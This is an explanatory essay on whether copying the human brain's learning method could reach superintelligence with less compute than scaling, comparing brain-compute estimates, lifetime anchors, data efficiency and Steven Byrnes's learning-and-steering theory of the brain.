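# Would reverse-engineering the human mind be a shortcut to superintelligence? The part played by body and learning environment

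## What would a shortcut through the human mind be?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The companies that hope to build it rely mainly on compute scaling, which means improving AI by using more computation and data to train and run it. An older proposal is to work out how the human mind works and build a machine on similar principles. Whether this would bring superintelligence sooner or more cheaply depends on which part of the mind engineers copy and what they hope to save.

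The answer also depends on how superintelligence is defined. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. By these definitions, a faithful copy of one person's mind would be AGI but far short of superintelligence.

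### How AI improves at present

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and a training run's total computation in FLOP. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better methods have also cut the FLOP needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third of what it was a year earlier. The researchers multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), bigger budgets (2.5 times) and better methods (3 times) to estimate that "effective compute", meaning computation adjusted for how well the methods use it, grows about tenfold a year.

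Much of this computation goes into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, initially set at random. Engineers feed it an enormous body of human writing, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and at each point the network predicts the next token. After every error, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more likely next time. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a good result. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after general text prediction have begun to overtake it as the most expensive part of training. After training, the numbers stay fixed, but the model can use more computation on a hard question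 by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### Three ways to copy a mind

Anyone who wants to copy a mind has to separate its permanent organisation from what it has learned. Cognitive scientists call the permanent part the cognitive architecture. It consists of the memory systems, learning rules, drives and control that stay the same as knowledge changes. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, define it as the fixed structure within which thinking takes place. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares it to the architecture of a building, which includes the floors, rooms and doors but not the tables, chairs and people.

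Whole brain emulation would copy both a brain's basic structure and what it has learned. Technicians would scan a particular brain and run a computer model of it detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In principle, nobody would have to know why the circuits work.

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that uses the brain's learning methods without copying any particular brain. To build it, researchers would have to understand how a brain turns experience into skill, but they could ignore much of the biology. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) argues for this route. It defines the target as the mind's "native data structure" and the core functions that operate on it, and warns that replicating cellular detail is not enough.

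The third route goes through psychology. Since the 1970s researchers have written programs that imitate how human thought is organised, based on experiments. The best known are ACT-R, which its makers built mainly to explain psychological data, and Soar, which treats thinking as a search through possible steps towards a goal. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes what these programs have in common. A small working memory holds the current situation and goals, a procedural memory holds know-how, and a declarative memory holds facts. On each cycle the procedural memory selects a single action, which changes the working memory for the next cycle.

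One of their examples shows the difference between architecture and knowledge. A one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and shuts the door after every item. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls its sequence of actions, finds that it keeps returning to the same situation, and learns to leave the door open while items remain on the counter. The ability to store and re-examine a record of past actions is part of the architecture, while the rule about the door is knowledge the robot had to acquire.

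Today's version of the psychological route uses language models as its parts. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, propose that engineers use existing theories of thought to decide how to connect a group of cooperating models. One of their examples is the Modular Agentic Planner, whose six modules follow accounts of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps with planning. The modules break up the task, propose actions, watch for errors, predict results, judge the predicted states and coordinate the whole. The planner achieves strong results on puzzles that take many steps. It is less clear that engineers need psychological theory to build such systems. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten historical architectures with forty-two modern systems and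 found many of the old mechanisms in the new ones, often because engineers had arrived at them independently, in which case the theory saved them no work.

### What each route has to find out

The usual way to distinguish such projects comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, argued that a full account of any information-processing device covers three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. His example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because only addition meets all of shoppers' expectations of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or sorted into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. The procedure may be the one taught in schools, which adds the digits from right to left and carries. The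 register's hardware is wires and transistors, but a child can follow the same procedure with a pencil.

The levels are "coupled, but only loosely", so an engineer can copy one without knowing the others. Emulation copies the hardware and relies on that to reproduce the procedure too. Brain-like AGI aims to copy the procedure by which a brain learns. The psychological route also aims to copy a procedure, but its target is the steps by which a mind that already knows a good deal solves a problem. Marr compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. His comparison is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to find the brain's learning method by cataloguing its cells, but it has much less force against emulation, which would copy the whole brain.

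Compute scaling also fits this scheme. Engineers choose what the system should compute by setting a training objective, such as next-token prediction, and training finds a procedure for doing it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that people understand the objective well, but the procedure remains obscure. That procedure may differ from the one people use. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29, but when researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in written text.

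Psychologists also use mistakes of this kind to work out which procedure a brain follows. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had one theory of what the brain computes when it combines the images from two eyes. That theory didn't settle which procedure the brain uses, and they wrote two different algorithms for it. Experiments on human perception ruled out the first and roughly supported the second.

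### Adult copies and newborn learners

The routes also differ in what they deliver on the first day. An emulation of an adult's brain would already have a language, decades of memories and perhaps a profession. A recovered learning method would start like a newborn, without any of these. It could become competent, but someone would have to give it experiences to learn from, and possibly a body with which to have them. *Creating Intelligence* argues that children have the same general intelligence as adults and merely lack the same volume of training data, but an engineer would still have to supply that data. This difference depends more on the age of the brain than on the technique, since an emulation of a newborn's brain would also need an upbringing.

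A newborn's brain already has regions connected to eyes, ears and muscles, and drives that make some things worth attending to. Anyone trying to recover the brain's learning method may have to recover this starting equipment too. But a digital learner would need to grow up only once, and could then be copied any number of times, because a computer can copy a system's memory state as exactly as its code, as Genewein and colleagues note. The psychological route largely avoids the problem of reproducing a child's development when it builds on language models, which have already learned from human text, but it then depends on the scaling it was supposed to be an alternative to.

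### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut could use less compute, take less research effort, or arrive at an earlier date. AI companies already find ways to use less compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls these improvements "compute multipliers" in a January 2025 essay that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. With a multiplier of two, a company can get the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. A design taken from the brain would be another multiplier, perhaps a very large one.

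A brain-like design could need far less compute than scaling and still reach superintelligence later. Suppose that it needs a thousandth of the compute, and that researchers take ten years to find it. Suppose also that the leading company today has a thousandth of the effective compute that scaling requires. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company closes the gap in three years, seven years before researchers find the brain-like design. But if growth stops after two years, the company remains a factor of ten short, and the brain-like design comes first.

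The size of the saving can also change over time. If methods improve threefold each year, ordinary progress would cancel a thousandfold advantage over today's methods in a little more than six years, unless the brain-like design could benefit from the same improvements. An approach that saves research effort can also need more computing. A small team might connect six language models according to a psychologist's diagram fairly quickly, but every answer would then take several runs of a model where one might have been enough. Emulation might require little theory but a great deal of scanning and computing.

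### The case for the brain and the case for scale

James DiCarlo, an engineer turned neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for reverse engineering in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018). He distinguishes conscious abilities such as logical reasoning, which AI researchers imitated from the 1950s onwards, from the unnoticed ones beneath them, such as recognising a face or following one voice at a party. Many algorithms might produce any one of these abilities, and engineers can use measurements of the brain to narrow the search. DiCarlo's main evidence is machine vision, where layered networks modelled on the visual system came to rival human performance in several domains from 2012. He also notes that the brain runs on 20 watts, against 20,000 for IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. But much of that efficiency may come from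 the brain's hardware, and a brain-like algorithm on ordinary chips would not inherit that part. Scaling has also produced machines that can do some of the things DiCarlo said no machine could, such as using language and creating mathematics. Zador, Fellous and colleagues make a more cautious case in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). They grant that scaling may well continue to produce gains, but expect it to leave three gaps: clumsiness in the physical world, brittle learning, and heavy use of energy and data. They want designs from neuroscience to be ready as insurance for when the current approach stops producing gains, whether in three years or in fifteen, so their case does not depend on the brain route being faster.

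Amodei gave the opposing case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Since 2017 he has held what he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which is closely related to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". It holds that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps rewarding improvement, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly. His evidence is that performance has risen predictably with more training, first in text prediction and now in reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues accept this record but are less sure that it settles the matter. They expect high-quality human text to run out later this decade, and they report a fairly broad consensus that the current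 approach needs additions to reach even human level. They also observe that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, and that breakthroughs come from better starting assumptions about where to search. DiCarlo hopes to get such assumptions from the brain.

Patel pressed Amodei on this point with an objection he loosely attributed to Sutton, that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei accepted that it is a puzzle that language models train on trillions of words or word fragments (tokens) while people encounter far fewer words. People therefore have much better sample efficiency, meaning that they need less experience to reach a given level of skill. He guessed that this probably does not matter, because a model starts from random numbers, so its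 training has to do some of what evolution did for the brain, and once trained it adapts quickly to whatever material a user gives it. If Amodei is right, a model's training should be compared with a childhood plus some share of the evolution that preceded it, and a brain-like design could offer a smaller saving than a comparison with childhood alone would suggest.

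## How much compute and data could a brain-like design save?

A brain-like design can save computation only if brains need less computation to learn than today's machines do. Nobody can measure a brain's computation directly, because neurons do not work in floating-point steps. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain, and then how long it would have to run to match the learning a person does while growing up.

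### The brain's speed

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of making this estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

His main method counts the brain's signals. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to each other across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (a 1 followed by 14 or 15 zeros) and assumes that each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of this range is ten thousand times the bottom because the synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the computation a neuron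 does when a spike arrives is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. This last uncertainty is probably the hardest to remove, since it depends on which biological details matter for thinking.

Carlsmith checked this range with other methods. Scaling up from AI systems that do some of the visual cortex's work gave him weak evidence that the range is not much too low, though some models of neurons in the retina imply higher figures. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so the brain's energy budget roughly limits how much it can compute. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He warned that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low numbers, and that a real computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access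 to it.

Reproducing the brain's biology would take far more compute than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for emulating a brain at three levels of detail. It also lists Eric Drexler's estimate of less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he reached by comparing narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. Brain-like AGI would leave out much of the biology, so its compute needs would be near the low end of these estimates.

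### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his figure in her "lifetime anchor", which assumes that training human-level AI takes as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She estimated that such a run would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like design, discusses her draft at length in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021).

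Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times Cotra's estimate for a childhood. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates what one site could do in a month. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so 20 runs of that size equal 400 childhoods. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, to more than double that number by the end of 2026, and by November Epoch AI ranked it as the largest in the world.

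The ratio of 500 inherits all the doubt in Carlsmith's estimate:

| Speed of the brain | Computation in thirty years | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.0005 |

Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, a brain-like design might cut training compute by a factor of between five and 50,000. Methods now improve threefold each year, so a factor of five equals only about eighteen months of progress. The comparison with Grok 4 could also understate the saving, because Grok 4 is only the largest training run on record. If reaching superintelligence by scaling takes a much larger run, a design that learned with as little compute as a brain would save more.

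### Twenty watts against a gigawatt

The brain runs on 20 watts, so it uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years. The data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At full power, it would use that much energy in 17 seconds.

New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, which works out to 1.6 kilowatts per H100. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed Carlsmith thought was enough for a brain. Such hardware therefore uses about 80 times as much energy as a brain for the same amount of computation. Grok 4's training took 500 times as many operations as a childhood, and multiplying the two factors gives an energy gap of about 40,000 times. A brain-like algorithm on ordinary chips could remove the factor of 500 but not the factor of 80.

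### Why Cotra gave the anchor 5%

Cotra multiplied 10²⁴ FLOP by about 1,000 to allow for machines learning less efficiently than brains. This raises the central estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the computation used to train Grok 4. By that estimate, a brain-like design saves nothing compared with the largest existing training run, so most of the argument is about whether the factor of 1,000 is justified.

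One of her reasons was that many AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts when running, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Byrnes replies that the amount of data today's models need is weak evidence about an algorithm that learns differently. He also thinks the comparison with nature counts the same disadvantage twice, because Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into the operations of a computer chip.

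Byrnes would set the factor well below one, because he expects simulating neurons to be wasteful. In the same way, a laptop takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Some animals have rings of neurons that produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace a ring of thirty with one line of code for a sine wave. But that is possible because scientists know what a rhythm circuit is for. Nobody yet knows how much of the learning machinery in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could be simplified this way.

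Even with the factor of 1,000 included, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Based on the known scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its size and training, she expected human-level AI to need more compute than the anchor's estimate. For that estimate to be enough, the network would have to be much smaller than she expected, and so far more efficient than anything natural selection had produced. It would also have to learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds, whereas the abilities that matter most may take much longer to test. She also argued that if a few hundred million dollars could buy such a powerful system, some rich company would probably have built one already.

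Byrnes answers that a different algorithm need not obey the same scaling laws, and that companies cannot use an algorithm nobody has discovered. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives the example of transformers, the networks behind language models, and older LSTM networks, whose performance follows different curves as size increases. This answers Cotra's objection in principle, but the difference between those curves falls far short of showing that a thousandfold gap is possible. Both replies also assume that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm quite unlike today's networks, and that people will be able to understand it. Byrnes adopted this assumption for the sake of argument and did not fully endorse it. Anyone who thinks the brain's method resembles existing networks has no reason to abandon those networks' scaling laws.

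### Could one graphics card be enough?

Byrnes goes much further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI that works at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that engineers have already had a few years to refine the algorithm.

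Byrnes's estimate follows Carlsmith's method but uses the lower values. With 10¹⁴ synapses, up to one spike a second and one FLOP per spike, the brain needs at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the card performs about 8×10¹³. For memory, Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised that limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his odds even though the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so his claim now depends on the brain storing well under 100 gigabytes.

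In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also expects human-level AI to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the example, that is about 2×10²² FLOP, or 1/25,000 of what Grok 4 used. If a brain-like AI takes little compute to run, it should also take little to train, because a brain learns while it works. Raising a twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation of one year of the engineer's work, whereas Byrnes cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI.

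But a card that only matched the brain's speed would need twenty years to train that engineer. Byrnes thinks many months might be enough, which would require the system to learn tens of times faster than a person. He expects a speed-up of more than a hundredfold from faster chips, running experiences in parallel and cutting out human inefficiencies. He also believes that implementing the brain's algorithm directly would take perhaps a hundred times less compute than simulating its neurons, but says he offers no justification for that number. His claim about training is therefore much more speculative than his claim about running a finished system, and he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s.

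### Cannell's rival model

Jacob Cannell, a critic whom Byrnes answers in his essay on hardware, thinks training would take about a thousand graphics cards, mainly because of memory. In Cannell's own model of intelligence, the capability of both brains and machines depends on total training compute, as long as the learning algorithm is reasonably flexible and efficient. He calculates this total by multiplying the operations in each learning step by the number of steps. In 2022 he estimated it at about 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee, 2×10²² for a raven, 3×10²³ for the language model GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human. This ranking roughly matches how general their abilities seem.

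If Cannell is right, copying the brain would bring little benefit. On his account, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that grew larger, trains for longer, and can learn through language what earlier generations found out. Machines should then match it after about as much training, regardless of how much neuroscience their engineers know.

Later models provide a rough test of Cannell's figures. GPT-4 used twice the training compute he estimated for a human upbringing, and Grok 4 used fifty times his estimate, yet GPT-4 was clearly not a general human-level intelligence. Grok 4 also learned from more text and other data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked its rivals' improved algorithms. Cannell could reply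 that he treated compute as a limit on what a system can do, and always required an efficient algorithm as well. But that leaves open his disagreement with Byrnes about how much more efficient an algorithm could be. The ranking of animals and AI models is also partly subjective, because no common test exists for a raven and GPT-3.

### Words heard and tokens read

The gap in data is easier to estimate than the gap in compute. Patel (2026) assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly a hundred thousand to a million times as many.

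Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which by itself would cut the gap to a factor of hundreds or thousands. He doubts that this explains much, since blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Their example shows that a mind can do without one of these senses, but it is weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole adds little, because a blind child still learns from sound, touch and movement.

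The brain's size is another possible explanation. It has about 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion adjustable numbers in a leading model by Patel's estimate, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022, shows how much size can help. It gives a model's prediction error as

E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

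where N is the number of adjustable numbers, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When engineers divide a compute budget between N and D in the best way, the middle term is about 0.8 times the last. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term altogether. The last term could then grow 1.8 times without raising the total error, and because D appears only to the power 0.28, this would allow about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. A factor of ten barely dents a gap of a hundred thousand, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether, as Byrnes also believes. An infinite model is of course far outside anything the researchers tested, and the law describes only the kind of network they fitted it to.

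### Does evolution count as training?

Dario Amodei explained the data gap by saying that a language model has to learn some of what evolution had already built into the brain. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. His figure is, if anything, too high, because three billion letters of DNA at two bits each would fit in less than one gigabyte. Evolution could have supplied the learning rules, the rough layout and the drives that shape what a child pursues, but most of the detailed wiring must come from experience.

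A learning method that is short to write down can still take a huge amount of computation to find. This is why the "evolution anchor", which counts the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, is vastly larger than the lifetime anchor. If engineers have to search blindly for a learning method as good as the brain's, they may have to repeat part of that computation. If they can work out the method by studying brains, they can skip that search, and 10²⁴ FLOP becomes a reasonable guide to the training that remains. Most of the effort in the brain-like route would then go into research.

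Evolution also cannot explain why models need so much data after their main training. Patel says AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill, and a model may attempt one practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

### Learning quickly after vast training

Recent results complicate the claim that machines learn inefficiently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. It expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. Earlier in 2026 the systems could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing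 GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between steps. With this second software, but at a different reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Part of the earlier weakness had come from how testers ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

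Astra therefore learns these games from less experience than a typical person needs. This weakens the case for Byrnes's 2023 view that people's great advantage over AI is working out how to do things they do not yet know how to do. But the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI.

However, a system can learn a new game in few moves and still have needed a lot of training beforehand. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of data before it played the games, and its score doesn't show how little would have been enough. The human players also had years of experience. A fair comparison of the learning methods would count everything each learner had taken in since it began. Patel tries this for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even when Patel adds the teenager's sixteen years of earlier life, he estimates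 that self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

For many kinds of work this inefficiency may not matter much. As Patel points out, a company pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so even very inefficient training can be profitable. More efficient learning would be most valuable where examples are scarce or slow to collect. Patel gives the example of robotics, where a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while AI systems still cannot do complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations.

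## Can the brain's learning method be found without understanding the whole brain?

The savings described so far require knowing how brains learn, and many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries. Steven Byrnes thinks the task is much smaller, because an engineer needs to understand only the learning method and can leave most of the brain unexplained.

Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet discovered. He makes the case in several essays and in a long series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January 2026. In his account, the rules by which something learns can be far simpler than what it learns. More than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts from scratch and acquires its abilities within a lifetime. The cortex has more or less the same design throughout. That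 design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

### Simple rules, complicated results

Artificial neural networks show that the rules for learning can be simple. nanoGPT, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code. A student can read the program in an afternoon, but nobody can say what most of the finished model's 124 million adjustable numbers do.

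In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes similarly distinguishes a circuit's mechanism from its job. He expects many of the brain's mechanisms to be hopelessly tangled. One of his examples is a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution in 1996. It worked partly through stray electrical effects between components, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Another example is the lobster's version of the rhythm circuit that a programmer could replace with one line of code. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram but, after decades of study, still can't fully explain it.

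He therefore expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident, or might help the worm in a situation that arises once in five generations, and a biologist can hardly tell which. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, so a researcher at least knows what needs explaining.

This is harder than the lobster example suggests. A steady beat is easy to describe, but the useful output of the cortex is learning, and most of the problem is describing learning precisely enough to program it. Byrnes says his belief that researchers already vaguely understand the cortex is a gut feeling without much justification.

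### The part that learns

In *Two subsystems* (2026), the third part of the series, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. At first its outputs are useless and might only make a baby twitch. They become useful through experience, like the outputs of a neural network whose training starts from random numbers. Evolution supplies the learning rules, the general wiring plan and some fixed settings, but no knowledge.

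This claim is stronger than the familiar claim that the brain is "plastic". In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes points out that almost any program contains values that change as it runs. A video game, for example, tracks a player's health without learning anything.

Experts disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch. According to Byrnes, the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts that the cortex learns this way, and Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both work on brain-inspired AI, would probably agree with most of Byrnes's picture. Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists would reject it, because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's division as a remarkable synthesis. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific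 training goals for different parts of the cortex.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested one supposedly built-in ability in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*. Monkeys normally develop patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Several monkeys raised without ever seeing a face developed no such patches, although their cortex had patches for other categories and a normal map of the visual field. Experience is evidently necessary for this specialization. A result for one category can't establish how the whole cortex develops, but faces had seemed among the most likely categories to have an innate module.

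### The part that steers

The steering system is the remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains built-in rules that work from birth. A mouse, for example, runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey.

The mouse's visual cortex couldn't trigger this alarm. It may eventually learn to recognise an approaching bird, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to the circuits for running away. So the brainstem has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus. Byrnes thinks this is why brains process sights, tastes and smells in two places.

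The steering system also rewards the learning system. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so their roughly similar learning systems end up with very different skills. A learner with no rewards would not improve. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would act at random forever if its programmers fixed its reward at zero.

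An engineer therefore has to build some kind of steering system, but Byrnes thinks a small part of the human one would be enough. He would include curiosity, at least early in training, and probably a drive to attend to people, language or technology. Without the second drive, a curious machine might keep finding patterns in clouds forever. The machine might also need the signals that help set up the learning system's structure. He expects hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts to be unnecessary. His evidence is that people with very different social instincts, including high-functioning sociopaths, still have general intelligence. Software can already detect human speech, so he thinks a competent researcher might get the necessary drives right after a couple of tries, but he also thinks the job might be extremely hard.

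Sociopaths are weaker evidence than Byrnes needs, because they lack only some social instincts, have nearly all the rest of the human steering system, and grew up among people who had all of it. Nobody has seen a mind develop with only curiosity and an interest in speech to drive it. The monkey experiment also complicates his list. He cites evidence that newborn babies' brainstems direct their attention to faces, but the monkeys that had never seen faces showed no preference for looking at them.

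Leaving out the social instincts would save work, but it is the outcome Byrnes fears most. He thinks kindness, guilt and the wish to behave ethically depend on these instincts, and nobody knows how the brain produces them. Companies would probably substitute drives of their own, such as one for increasing a bank balance.

### Is the cortex all one design?

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. If all the units learn the same way, researchers only need to work out how one of them learns.

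Experiments on ferrets support him. *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) describes ferrets that had surgery at birth to redirect their optic nerves, in one half of the brain, to the region that normally handles sound. The researchers trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. The cortex that normally processes sound had learned to process visual input, though it produced less sharp vision than visual cortex does.

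Cortical areas also differ clearly. In *Shared and Distinct Transcriptomic Cell Types across Neocortical Areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) sorted neurons from two distant areas of the mouse cortex by which genes were active in them, and found 133 types of cell. The two areas shared nearly all the types that inhibit other neurons, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one area.

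Different cells can still follow the same learning rule, just as the layers of an artificial network can differ in size but learn by the same procedure. Byrnes's theory allows regions to have different innate settings, and he has said that the cortex needs suitable connections between its regions from the start. This makes the theory harder to refute, and it also makes it harder to estimate how much work engineers would have to do. Researchers might find the settings by trial and error if only a dozen matter, but they may have to measure them in real brains if thousands do.

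*The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the software research company Galois, suggests that AI researchers overrate the cortex because its fairly uniform layers resemble their own networks. Several other learning and memory systems work in parallel with the cortex. Byrnes agrees that these systems matter and counts the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum as parts of the learning system. But this means his "simple" method consists of several learning algorithms and a plan for connecting them.

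### How much can a small genome hold?

In *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also starts from the small size of the genome, but he uses it to argue for innate structure. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so a list of every connection's target would take 3.7×10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds about 6×10⁹ bits, so the list would be some 600,000 times too large to fit in it.

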